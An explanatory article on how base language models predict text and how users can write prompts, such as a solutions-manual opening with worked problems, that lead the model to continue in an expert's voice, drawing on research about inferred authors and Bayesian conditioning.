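# Prompting a language model to answer as an expert would

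## Why a text predictor is not an oracle but can be made to act as one

A large language model is a program that estimates what text is likely to follow a given piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on such models, after further training that makes them behave as assistants. Without that training, a model has no particular tendency to answer questions. It continues documents, and a document that contains a question can continue in many ways. A user can still get a good answer by writing the opening of a document in which a good answer would come next, such as a signed entry in a reference work. Users of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, worked out this technique largely through hands-on use. The reasoning behind it still applies to instructing chatbots, and it helps explain why they sometimes fall out of character.

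### How a language model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

During pre-training, developers run the model over a very large body of documents. Web pages usually make up much of it, along with textbooks, academic papers, computer code and some machine-written text (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025, *Position*). At each position, the model receives a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal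 numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the penalty. The penalty does not measure truth separately, so a false sentence receives the same penalty as a true one if the model gave both the same probability.

To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this process, called sampling, a few hundred times produces a page of prose. The user's text is the prompt, and the text that sampling adds is the continuation. Supplying a prompt is a form of conditioning because it restricts the texts the model could produce to those that begin with the prompt.

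Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use "base model" only for a model that has gone through pre-training and no later phase. In practice, the boundary has become less clear. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes an intermediate phase, midtraining, in which developers mix general text with more specialised material, often code, mathematics and examples formatted as an instruction and a response. Chan and colleagues count this phase as part of pre-training. Many recent base models have therefore been trained on far more worked answers than a plain sample of the web contains, and results from GPT-3 may not fully apply to them.

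Post-training turns a base model into a chat assistant. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, illustrated the need for it in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). A user who asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get text about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because the model treated the request as "text on a random webpage". To fix this, OpenAI had people write example responses and rank the outputs of several models, then trained GPT-3 on the results, as it described in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The raters preferred a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

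The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pre-training, and OpenAI suggested that it "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users had struggled to reach with prompts. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation. Both post-training and a well-chosen prompt can do this.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), written years before these models existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible advanced AI systems into types. He was concerned with machines far more capable than people, and with which designs people could hope to control. According to the chapter summary in the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly toward long-range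 objectives. The remaining type, the tool, is a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". Later writers often replace the sovereign with the broader category of agent, a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. The paper found that an oracle would be hard to control, even though it had seemed like the cautious choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubted that anyone could build an oracle without goals. He argued that a machine that answers hard questions must decide what to think about and how to gather knowledge, and that making these decisions well already takes a powerful goal-directed process. Bostrom allowed that an oracle might be either an agent that can act only through its answers or a mere tool.

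Base models came to answer questions in a way this debate had hardly considered. "Simulators", a September 2022 essay by a researcher writing as janus, argues that a base model fits none of the earlier categories of AI. Marks and colleagues list the essay among the forerunners of their own account.

Developers who train an agent by trial and error let it act and then reward it according to the results of its actions. Pre-training instead scores each prediction against a document that already exists, so the model's output has no consequences that could affect the score. The documents also record people with incompatible aims, and the same model will continue a speech for a policy and a speech against it. Many predictions, such as the year in a date stamp, don't involve anyone's aims at all.

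A base model is not an oracle, because an oracle would be trained to be correct, while pre-training makes a model realistic. A realistic model has to predict what people write even when they are wrong, joking or lying. A model that always produced true statements would be poor at predicting fiction. Pre-training also doesn't teach a model to always answer a question, since in real documents a question may be followed by another question or a change of subject.

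janus treated the genie and the tool more briefly. Following instructions and performing a specialised task are patterns that a base model can reproduce among many others, and training aims at neither. On the tool the argument is weaker than it looks. janus took a tool to be a system optimised for one particular task, which a base model plainly is not. Bostrom's own definition asks only that the designers did not aim at goal-directed behaviour, and a base model arguably meets it. What survives is a narrower and more useful claim: a base model's type tells a user very little about what it will write, because that depends on the prompt.

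Even with better training documents, a realistic continuation can be incorrect. Chan and colleagues point out that good textbooks print wrong answers on purpose to explain the mistake. A base model given a multiple-choice question in textbook format may therefore continue with a wrong option and correctly explain why it is wrong. They found such passages in an open model's training data, including one about a common error in supply-and-demand analysis. They conclude that researchers cannot treat a base model's output as an attempt at a correct answer, and that any correct reasoning in it is incidental to what training optimised.

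Pre-training aims at prediction, but it also builds a great deal of knowledge and skill. Marks and colleagues observe that a model given "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution can reliably predict the rest only if it has learned to multiply. The wrong option in the textbook case is not evidence that the model doesn't know the right one.

### The model and the characters it writes

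The essay takes its title from janus's proposal to distinguish the simulator from what it simulates. The simulator is the trained model, a fixed rule that takes a text and gives probabilities for the next token. The things it simulates, which janus called simulacra, are the people and processes that appear in the text as sampling extends it. The model is like the laws of physics, which govern both a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, even though we attribute the failure only to the student.

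Marks and colleagues give an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the prompt, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post that he has been quietly pursuing for months. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference that ruins her chances. To write this, the model needs some representation of what Linda believes, what David wants, and the author telling the story. The model does not itself have the characters' wants, and it could as easily have continued a story in which David steps aside. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, compares such characters to Hamlet, whose psychology people can sensibly discuss although he does not exist. These characters, human or artificial, are called personas. Whether the distinction between model and persona holds up after post-training is a separate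 dispute.

Critics of the essay have objected to the word "simulator" because it suggests that the model internally steps through the process that produced a text, which is impossible for some predictions. Consider a document that gives a cryptographic hash (a short code that a program computes from a longer text) and then the text behind it. The writer started with the text and computed the hash from it. A predictor sees the hash first and would have to run the computation backwards, which is much harder. Defenders reply that the simulation happens when text is sampled from the model. On this view, the text so far is the state of a small world, and the model supplies the rule for how that state changes. The prompting method needs only this weaker sense of "simulator", which implies nothing about how the model works internally.

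The same distinction led janus to a general thesis that builds on Bostrom's argument that intelligence and goals are independent, so a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. If agents can also be predicted, then a predictive model can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to the limit of its own power. For example, a program that predicts chess games well has to predict beginners' blunders as well as masters' moves, and as it improves, its simulated beginners become more convincing. The thesis assumes that training has produced a model aimed only at prediction. In practice, a more capable model does not by itself give more capable answers, because the prompt also determines whose answer the model predicts.

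### One question in three documents

janus stated the method in a single condition: to get an oracle's behaviour from a base model, one must supply a text whose predicted continuation coincides with what an oracle would output. The user leaves the model as it is and looks for a document in which the realistic continuation and the correct one are the same.

An invented example shows how much the document matters. The question is why summer is warmer than winter. The cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis, but many people believe the Earth is nearer to the Sun in summer.

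| Document | What the user supplies | What a good predictor might write |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed reference work | An entry headed "Seasons", with the names of an astronomer and two reviewers, breaking off at "The cause of the seasons is" | "the tilt of the Earth's axis, about 23.4 degrees. Distance from the Sun does not explain them, since the Earth is closest to it in early January." |
| Forum thread | A post titled "dumb question, why is it hotter in summer??" and the username of the first person to reply | "cause were closer to the sun lol" |
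| Comic story | A scene in which a child puts the question to an innkeeper who has never admitted to not knowing something | "The Sun winters abroad, same as anyone with money." |

The model and its knowledge of astronomy are the same in each row. In the comic story, a correct lecture on axial tilt would be a bad prediction, since the joke depends on the innkeeper being wrong. In the forum thread, either explanation could follow, because some people who reply to such posts do know the answer. Suppose that 70% of threads with this opening go on to the distance explanation and 30% to the tilt. A model that assigns those probabilities incurs an average penalty of 0.61. A model that puts 99% on the tilt, because that explanation is true, and 1% on distance incurs 3.23. Training pushes the second model toward the 70–30 split, and sampling from that split gives the wrong explanation 70% of the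 time.

The reference work gives the right answer because astronomers and their reviewers usually get this point right. The model uses the prompt as evidence of what kind of text this is and who is writing it, and bases its prediction on that. It is still predicting what such a work would print, so where experts share an error, the most realistic entry contains the error too.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a very small change in text can affect a base model's accuracy. The researchers tested Olmo-3-7B, a model whose training data is public, on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test. Unaided, it solved 42% of the problems on a single attempt. They then fixed the first two tokens of each response, a full stop with a blank line and the word "Okay". These tokens contain no instruction or worked example, but when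 the model continued from them, its accuracy rose to 78%. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, reached 75%.

The effect came from the midtraining data, where "Okay" opens 83% of the machine-written records of step-by-step problem solving. To test whether this association was the cause, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller midtraining set and retrained the model from an earlier stage. Accuracy after the opening "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, about the level that "Okay" reached on the same data. Without the edit, the model had responded to that opening on one problem by inventing a different problem about chicken nuggets.

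These experiments show that the training documents behind an opening determine what the model writes after it. In a further run, the researchers replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. The opening that had raised the original model's accuracy to 78% then led the retrained model to write a new question instead of solving the one it was given, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%. The experiments tested only one opening word and a machine-made genre that GPT-3 never saw, so they do not show that an astronomer's name at the head of an entry would work as well.

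## How a prompt tells the model who is writing

The names at the top of the reference-work entry on the seasons are evidence about the writer, though they contain no information about the tilt of the Earth's axis. The kind of writer that a model's predictions imply is called the inferred author.

### The mixture of authors

One formula combines two estimates, of who is writing and of what such a person would write next:

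P(answer | prompt) = Σₐ P(a | prompt) × P(answer | a, prompt)

The sum runs over the possible authors, a. Each contributes the chance that this author would give the answer, weighted by the chance that this author is the one writing. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

P(a | prompt) ∝ P(a) × P(prompt | a)

P(a), the prior, is the author's share of the training documents. P(prompt | a), the likelihood, is the chance that this author would write the text in the prompt. The sign ∝ means that the weights still have to be divided by their total so that they add up to 1.

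Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* when the formula holds exactly. Each training text must be produced by a hidden source drawn at random from a fixed population. For such texts, this weighted mixture is the predictor with the lowest average penalty. Even then, a real model only comes close to it, because its data, size and training time are limited. The web is also much messier than the formula assumes, so experiments have to test how well the formula describes an actual language model.

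Suppose that experts write 5% of the documents that contain a certain kind of hard question, and answer correctly 90% of the time. Laypeople write 60% and are right 40% of the time. Jokers write the other 35% and are right 10% of the time. If the prompt is the question alone, each group is weighted by its share of the documents, so the chance of a correct answer is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.1, or 32%.

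Now the user puts the question into a scholarly format. Suppose 50% of experts' documents look like this, compared with 5% of laypeople's and 2% of jokers'. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.025, 0.030 and 0.007. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the weights in the table, and the chance of a correct answer rises to about 57%. A layperson is still the most likely author because the prior for laypeople was so much higher.

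Next, the user adds two earlier hard questions with correct answers. An expert gets both right with probability 0.81, a layperson with 0.16 and a joker with 0.01. These two correct answers are enough to make the expert by far the most likely author.

| Prompt | Expert | Layperson | Joker | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 5% | 60% | 35% | 32% |
| Scholarly format | 40% | 48% | 11% | 57% |
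| Scholarly format and two correct answers | 81% | 19% | 0.3% | 80% |
| Question with a boast | 2% | 25% | 73% | 19% |

The last row starts again from the priors, and the user now announces that the world's greatest expert will answer. Experts and laypeople each introduce an answer this way 2% of the time, compared with 10% for jokers. The announcement therefore doesn't help distinguish experts from laypeople, but it makes both less likely and jokers more likely, so accuracy falls below that of the bare question.

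Only the ratios between likelihoods affect the estimate of who is writing, so a format that every kind of author uses equally often doesn't change it, however learned it looks. Even a prompt that made it certain that an expert was writing would give a correct answer only 90% of the time.

The weight the model gives each possible writer keeps changing after the prompt ends, because each sampled token joins the text that the model reads. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, points out that a model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs and that information about the speaker builds up, partly by chance, as the model samples text. If the first answer in the scholarly document is wrong, the chance that the next one is right drops from 57% to 38%.

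### Cameras and observations

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains what a prompt can and cannot establish by comparing a language model to a program that predicts camera images. The comparison comes from a thought experiment by Paul Christiano and others about a diamond in a vault. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the camera may show the same picture as if the diamond were still there. If the program only predicts the picture, its user cannot tell from the prediction whether the diamond has been stolen.

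For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training text. People write things, some of what they write reaches the internet, developers collect and filter it, and software splits it into tokens. To predict this text well, a model needs some representation of the world behind it. Given part of a text, the model's predictions should reflect the states of the world that would most probably have produced that text. Hubinger and colleagues call this inference from text to world "back inference". They offer it as a way of thinking about predictors and do not claim that the network contains a literal procedure for it.

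Back inference can go from later events to earlier ones. A report that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure was already there yesterday. The inference also depends on what information the model has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a prompt in which Evan Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might predict that he is going home to his family. A model with data showing that he grew up in the Bay Area would need another explanation, perhaps an earthquake. The user chooses the prompt but doesn't directly control which explanation of it the model will treat as most likely.

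A user can therefore condition the model on observations but never directly on facts. Hubinger and colleagues call such a condition an observation conditional. Typing "written by an astronomer" restricts the model to texts that contain those words, which students, novelists and pranksters can also write. The words help only to the extent that they accompany text by real astronomers in the training data. A web address or a date attached to every training document would be stronger evidence, but Hubinger and colleagues note that people could fake or mislabel these too. The boast in the table fails because it conditions the model only on somebody having said that an expert was writing.

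Hubinger and colleagues also tried this on a GPT-3.5 model. They gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", alignment being the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The continuation began with a statement that no single solution exists, which is a fair prediction of what a paper with that title would have contained. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, ARC being the Alignment Research Center, the continuation said that the report "presents a full solution". Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that they had obtained a document claiming to solve the problem. It might not be the model's best attempt, and the passage they print promises principles and strategies without giving any. The model had also gone through post-training, which makes the result harder to interpret.

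Speaking of an "author" is a simplification. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a capable model could represent a writer in isolation, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expect it to represent the writer's immediate situation in some detail and more distant parts of the world more coarsely. In the joker example, the model is better understood as representing a whole situation, including the forum and the readers the joke is meant for.

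### Evidence that models represent authors

The formula could describe a model's output even if nothing inside the model corresponded to an author. Andreas makes the stronger claim that language models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations affect what the models write.

Andreas illustrates both with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them without labeling who wrote each one. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% were consistent with an A-believer, 33% with a B-believer, and 36% only with an author who believes everything. He also trained a linear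 probe, a simple classifier, on the network's internal activity. The probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the activity at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network from its average internal state for A-believers, it generated A propositions 89% of the time.

The type of author was the only hidden variable in that data, so we would expect the network to learn it. Chess records are a harder test because real people produced them. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained a model to predict the next character in 16 million online games. The text contained the moves but not the players' ratings. A probe could still distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same probe reached 69.3% on a network with random parameters, so training accounts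 for the difference.

Karvonen then changed the model's estimate of skill directly, by adding to its internal activity a vector that points from weak play towards strong play. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the model's win rate against the chess program Stockfish (level 0) from 16.7% to 43.2%. In games from the normal starting position, the rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the model predicts the game as if weak players were playing it. We would expect this from the mixture formula, since random moves are evidence of a weak player.

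For ordinary language, Andreas draws on results from TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of these prompts contained information about the test questions. But the Professor Smith prompt also described a wish to answer truthfully, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the professor from that of the description.

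A truthful author is useful only if truthfulness carries over from one subject to another. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that it does because truthful writers share features, such as a formal style, that let a model group them into one persona. They tested Alpaca, which had already gone through some post-training, and found that a probe could use the model's internal activity on the question alone to predict whether the coming answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%, which was better than guessing but left a lot unexplained.

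They then trained Alpaca further on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others that were factually unrelated. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary quiz questions brought no improvement, so practice with the format cannot explain the gain. Part of the gain may still come from the test itself, because many of its questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of misconceptions, the score rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although training on false answers still clearly lowered it.

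In their most informative experiment, Joshi and colleagues invented authors who wrote equations using several made-up operators, each with a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false one. In one version of the data, some authors were right about nearly every operator and others were wrong about nearly every one. A model trained on this data predicted that a new truthful author would also be right about an operator that author had never used. In the other version, each author was right about a different selection of operators. A model trained on that data predicted false answers for the most truthful newcomer on an operator the newcomer had not used, because the author the newcomer most resembled had been wrong about it.

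This gives one reason a scholarly format can help with a question that no scholar in the training data has answered. People who write that way are right about many different things. By the same reasoning, the format would carry little information in a field where careful and careless writers sound alike. The experiment made the task easier than it is in real text, though, because each equation began with a label identifying its author.

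Probes on the same arithmetic model could recover both the true and the false answer to an equation, whichever kind of author the prompt named. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and that the inferred persona determines which one it outputs.

Researchers have found something similar for character traits in larger models. Marks and colleagues describe internal features that are active when people in the training text are sarcastic or secretive. When researchers strengthen one of these features in a chat model, the Assistant (the persona the model writes as by default) becomes sarcastic or secretive too.

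### Whether it is inference or a set of heuristics

Most of these results could be true even if the model doesn't infer who is writing. Perhaps a model contains many separate associations, such as between footnotes and careful sentences or between misspellings and wrong answers, and their combined effect only resembles inference about an author. Hubinger and colleagues include "a loose collection of heuristics" in their list of what a language model might be, and consider some versions of the idea still plausible.

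The experiments with "Okay" and "Chicken" in the previous section don't show whether the model is doing Bayesian inference or has only learned an association. Retraining made "Chicken" a good opening for solving mathematics problems, and this could be a learned association. However, a perfect Bayesian predictor would have used "Chicken" in the same way, because in the edited training data the word was evidence that a solution would follow. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to look inside the network or measure whether evidence adds up in the proportions that Bayes' rule requires.

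The best evidence from inside a network comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers, the type of network that current language models use, on sequences from artificial sources with a few hidden states. For such a source, one can calculate exactly what an ideal observer should believe about the hidden state after each token. In one case, these beliefs form a fractal when plotted. The researchers found the same fractal in the network's internal activity, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

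A second source had several belief states that lead to identical predictions for the next token, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched the distances between ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Simple rules for choosing the next token would not need to distinguish these states. So training on prediction alone can produce real Bayesian inference, at least when the source is simple enough.

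Tests on real language models show something rougher. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave chat models up to 128 yes-or-no answers in the manner of a particular persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then measured how likely the next answer was to match. They describe the logarithm of the odds on the persona as

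log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b reflects the prior, N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of a vector added to the model's internal activity. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. Under ideal inference α would be zero and every example would add the same amount, but later examples added less. With α correcting for this, the formula predicted behaviour at values of m left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. The fit is impressive, but it covers a choice between only two options, and mechanisms other than inference can also produce an S-shaped curve.

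Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested base models in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, using prompts that included one about a speaker's favourite novelist. They measured how much more probability a model gave the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" when it came from an admirer of Jane Austen than from an admirer of Shakespeare. From this, Bayes' rule gives how far the odds on Austen should move once the sentence is in the prompt. Over 6,460 such cases, the expected and actual shifts correlated at between 0.48 and 0.74, and larger models generally did better. But the shift was too small in every model, and in those whose figures are listed, the log odds moved by only 30% to 48% of the required amount. Imran and colleagues are unsure why, but suspect the unusual wording of some of the evidence played a part.

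If a model under-reacted this much, moving its log odds only 40% as far as it should, the scholarly format in the example would raise the chance of a correct answer from 32% to 39%, instead of to 57%. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting which changes to a prompt will help than for predicting how much they will help.

Falck, Wang and Holmes found another departure from Bayes' rule in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). When the order of the data does not matter, a Bayesian predictor's forecast should stay the same on average as it adds its own samples to the data. The language models they tested met this condition over short runs but drifted over longer ones. This suggests that when a model samples a long document, its guess about who is writing may shift even when nothing in the text justifies the change.

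In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models for explicit probabilities as evidence accumulated. When the models answered directly, they soon departed from Bayes' rule, and the newer ones often picked the right hypothesis but gave it too much or too little probability. They came close to the exact answer on simple problems when they could reason in writing first. A base model continuing an encyclopedia entry does not reason in writing about who its author is, so the results for direct answers are probably more relevant here.

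Asking a model directly who wrote a text is also a poor way to find out what it has inferred. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gave six base models and their post-trained versions German texts written by people and by AI systems. Probes of the models' internal activity separated the two groups well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the human texts as more machine-like. Simple counts of word sequences also separated the texts, so the internal representation may consist of little more than such counts.

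Good inference about an author can still produce mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six leading models misjudged writers' ages and had poorly calibrated confidence in their guesses. The test deliberately used texts that went against the usual link between formal writing and age. That link often holds in ordinary text, so a reader who relied on it sensibly would have made many of the same mistakes. A prompt written in an expert's style depends on the same kind of link, between how people write and what they know.

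## Writing a document that an expert would finish

A user can apply the link between how experts write and what they know by writing the opening of a document and stopping where the expert's answer would begin. Suppose the question is whether the hole in a steel ring gets wider or narrower when someone heats it. The hole gets wider, because heat enlarges every dimension of the ring in the same proportion, which is why mechanics heat a ring before sliding it onto a tight shaft. Many people say narrower because they picture the metal expanding into the hole. The indented lines below make up a prompt for this question.

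### The kind of document

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, advise users to look for a prompt that fits the continuation they want and does not fit others. Their example is the instruction "Translate French to English", followed by a colon and a French sentence. Most often, when this prompt fails, the model writes a second French sentence, since the passage to be translated could be longer than one sentence. Adding a line break after the French or specifying "this French sentence" in the instruction helps. Putting "French:" before the source and "English:" on the next line is even more reliable, because almost nothing but a translation could follow.

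Several kinds of document might answer the question about the ring. An encyclopedia entry on thermal expansion is usually correct, but it may never mention rings. Question-and-answer sites contain this sort of question, along with wrong answers, jokes and requests for clarification. A textbook may print a wrong answer on purpose, as Chan and colleagues found. A solutions manual for teachers answers every problem and shows the working, and its readers would complain about mistakes. But the web probably contains far fewer manuals than forum threads, so the model has had less practice predicting them.

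A base model may never have learned the layout of a chatbot conversation. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when the prompt contained the chat format's special markers, so the researchers switched to plain text that began "Answer the following question."

Models also differ in how much they benefit from a template, a fixed wording placed around each question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) compared six base models with and without one. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template. The Qwen2.5 models did best without a template, answering every question, perhaps because their training data already contained many questions with answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template, which the researchers took as a sign that it was close to a pure base model.

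The prompt for the ring therefore begins with a plain heading:

> Solutions Manual for Instructors

This makes the author less likely to be a forum user, a storyteller, or someone who only asks questions, such as a student looking for help or a teacher writing a problem sheet.

### Source and date

Naming a source in the prompt can change what the model attempts. In the example from Hubinger and colleagues, the model wrote an evasive text when given only the title of the alignment paper. When the ARC label came before the title, the model appeared to attempt a solution. Each text came from their first try with that prompt, so they did not select the pair to support their point, but the model was already post-trained.

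Hubinger and colleagues also tried some of their prompts on davinci, a base model. They always selected the most probable token, and the output was mostly repetition and memorised text. The model still seemed to predict that a paper with the plain title would contain no solution. This is some evidence that the evasion occurs in base models, but there is no evidence that the ARC label prevents it there.

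An earlier version of their example used a future date instead of the ARC label, because they expected later researchers to know more. They dropped it when further tests left them unsure whether the effect was real. GPT-3.5 tended to write as if it were the present, whatever the date. A related model often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic, but it was inconsistent and might reject an article dated 2050 yet accept the same article dated 2100.

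A past date is safer. It should be late enough for experts to have settled the question and early enough for the training data to cover the period well. Almost any recent decade works for a question about thermal expansion, but a date ten years back could produce obsolete advice about drug doses or software.

The user also has to decide whether to name a person. Reynolds and McDonell recommend well-known figures for open-ended questions, because a name conveys views and a manner that would otherwise take paragraphs to describe. The name also brings that person's biases. Letting the model choose the person is risky. In one of their prompts, a machine called the Expert Generator finds whoever is best qualified to say how to align advanced AI with human aims. GPT-3 filled in Elon Musk, and its narrator expressed surprise that the expert was a businessman.

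The ring question needs no particular point of view, so an ordinary note about checking serves better than a famous physicist:

> Third edition, 2016. Two instructors worked each problem independently.
>
> Chapter 4. Thermal expansion

The note makes it less likely that the document was written by a student posting unchecked homework. It is as modest as such notes usually are, because a heading with too many credentials could lead the model to treat the document as fiction.

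### Solved questions

Few-shot examples show what an answer looks like in this document and how good its author is. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3 and measured how much such examples help. They gave the model an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one example (one-shot), or as many examples as would fit in its 2,048-token window, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). These are the percentages it got right on three tests of factual knowledge and on LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage:

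| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

Examples helped only a little on TriviaQA but nearly tripled the score on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data. On LAMBADA, a prompt without examples doesn't show that the passage ends after one more word, so they laid out the examples as sentences with a blank to fill. A single example gave a worse result than none, perhaps because the model needs several to recognise the pattern.

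The paper's title implies that GPT-3 learns a task from its examples, but Reynolds and McDonell argued that in many cases the examples only indicate which of the model's existing skills to use. They tested this on French-to-English translation with two smaller versions of GPT-3, scoring the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

On the larger version, Brown and colleagues' style of prompt scored 18.7 without examples and 27.9 with ten. The bare labels "French:" and "English:" scored 33.3 without examples. A prompt in which a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase" scored 32.9. Adding one example to the bare labels lowered their score to 27.6, because the model tended to treat the example and the new sentence as parts of one story.

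The results for the smaller version were less clear. The bare labels scored 23.5, below the 25.1 of the original prompt with ten examples, and only the masterful translator prompt scored higher, at 26.5. Brown and colleagues had also reported 38.3 for the larger model with 64 examples, higher than any of the new prompts scored, and Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test. Their strongest evidence is how the original prompt failed without examples. GPT-3 often didn't try to translate, but wrote more French or printed a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in.

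Recent work on base models supports much of their view. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had Llama 3.1 models judge whether claims were true, using prompts that contained examples randomly labelled "true" or "false". On three tests, these examples gave between 53% and 93% of the improvement that many correctly labelled examples gave, so most of the benefit came from seeing the task and its format. Correct labels still helped the models judge solutions to school mathematics problems, where accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels and reached about 68% with correct ones. On a fourth test, guessing a blogger's gender, random labels did worse than no examples at all.

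Leaving out solved examples can reduce accuracy. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 base models similar judging tasks, using a carefully refined prompt that makes a base model act as a general assistant. Without solved examples, the models often did no better than guessing.

A user who doesn't know the right answers can sometimes get usable examples from the model. Wen and colleagues start with a few randomly labelled cases, then have the model label others based on those already labelled. Their program searches for a set in which each label is easy to predict from the rest and no two labels contradict each other. On TruthfulQA and school mathematics, the resulting labels worked as well as correct ones. The method fails if the user wants something the model would not think of. For example, it did no better than chance at identifying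 "better" poems when "better" meant mentioning the sun.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing the full method, and on one test the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. A simpler procedure, which feeds the model's predictions back as examples after removing contradictions, recovered 83% to 100% of the available gain. Part of the result on TruthfulQA may be spurious, because the rule for spotting contradictions there used the true labels. Shrivastava and colleagues also expect such methods to fail where people consistently hold a false belief, which is the problem with the heated ring. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) adds that without known answers, a user cannot check whether the examples contain a reasonable balance of "true" and "false".

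The choice of examples can also bias the answer. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) used a base version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters to complete lists of facts. For numerical questions, the prompt contained one example from each fifth of the range of known answers, so the example answers were not all of a similar size.

A solved problem for the manual should resemble the new question without giving away its answer:

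> Problem 4.1. A copper pipe 10 m long warms from 10 °C to 60 °C. Find the change in length.
>
> Working: Copper expands by about 17 millionths of its length per degree, so the change is 0.000017 × 50 × 10 m = 0.0085 m.
>
> Result: The pipe becomes 8.5 mm longer.

A worked problem in the prompt makes it less likely that the document's author is someone who answers from intuition or lists problems without solving them. A real prompt should include several worked problems, because a single example lowered scores on LAMBADA and in translation.

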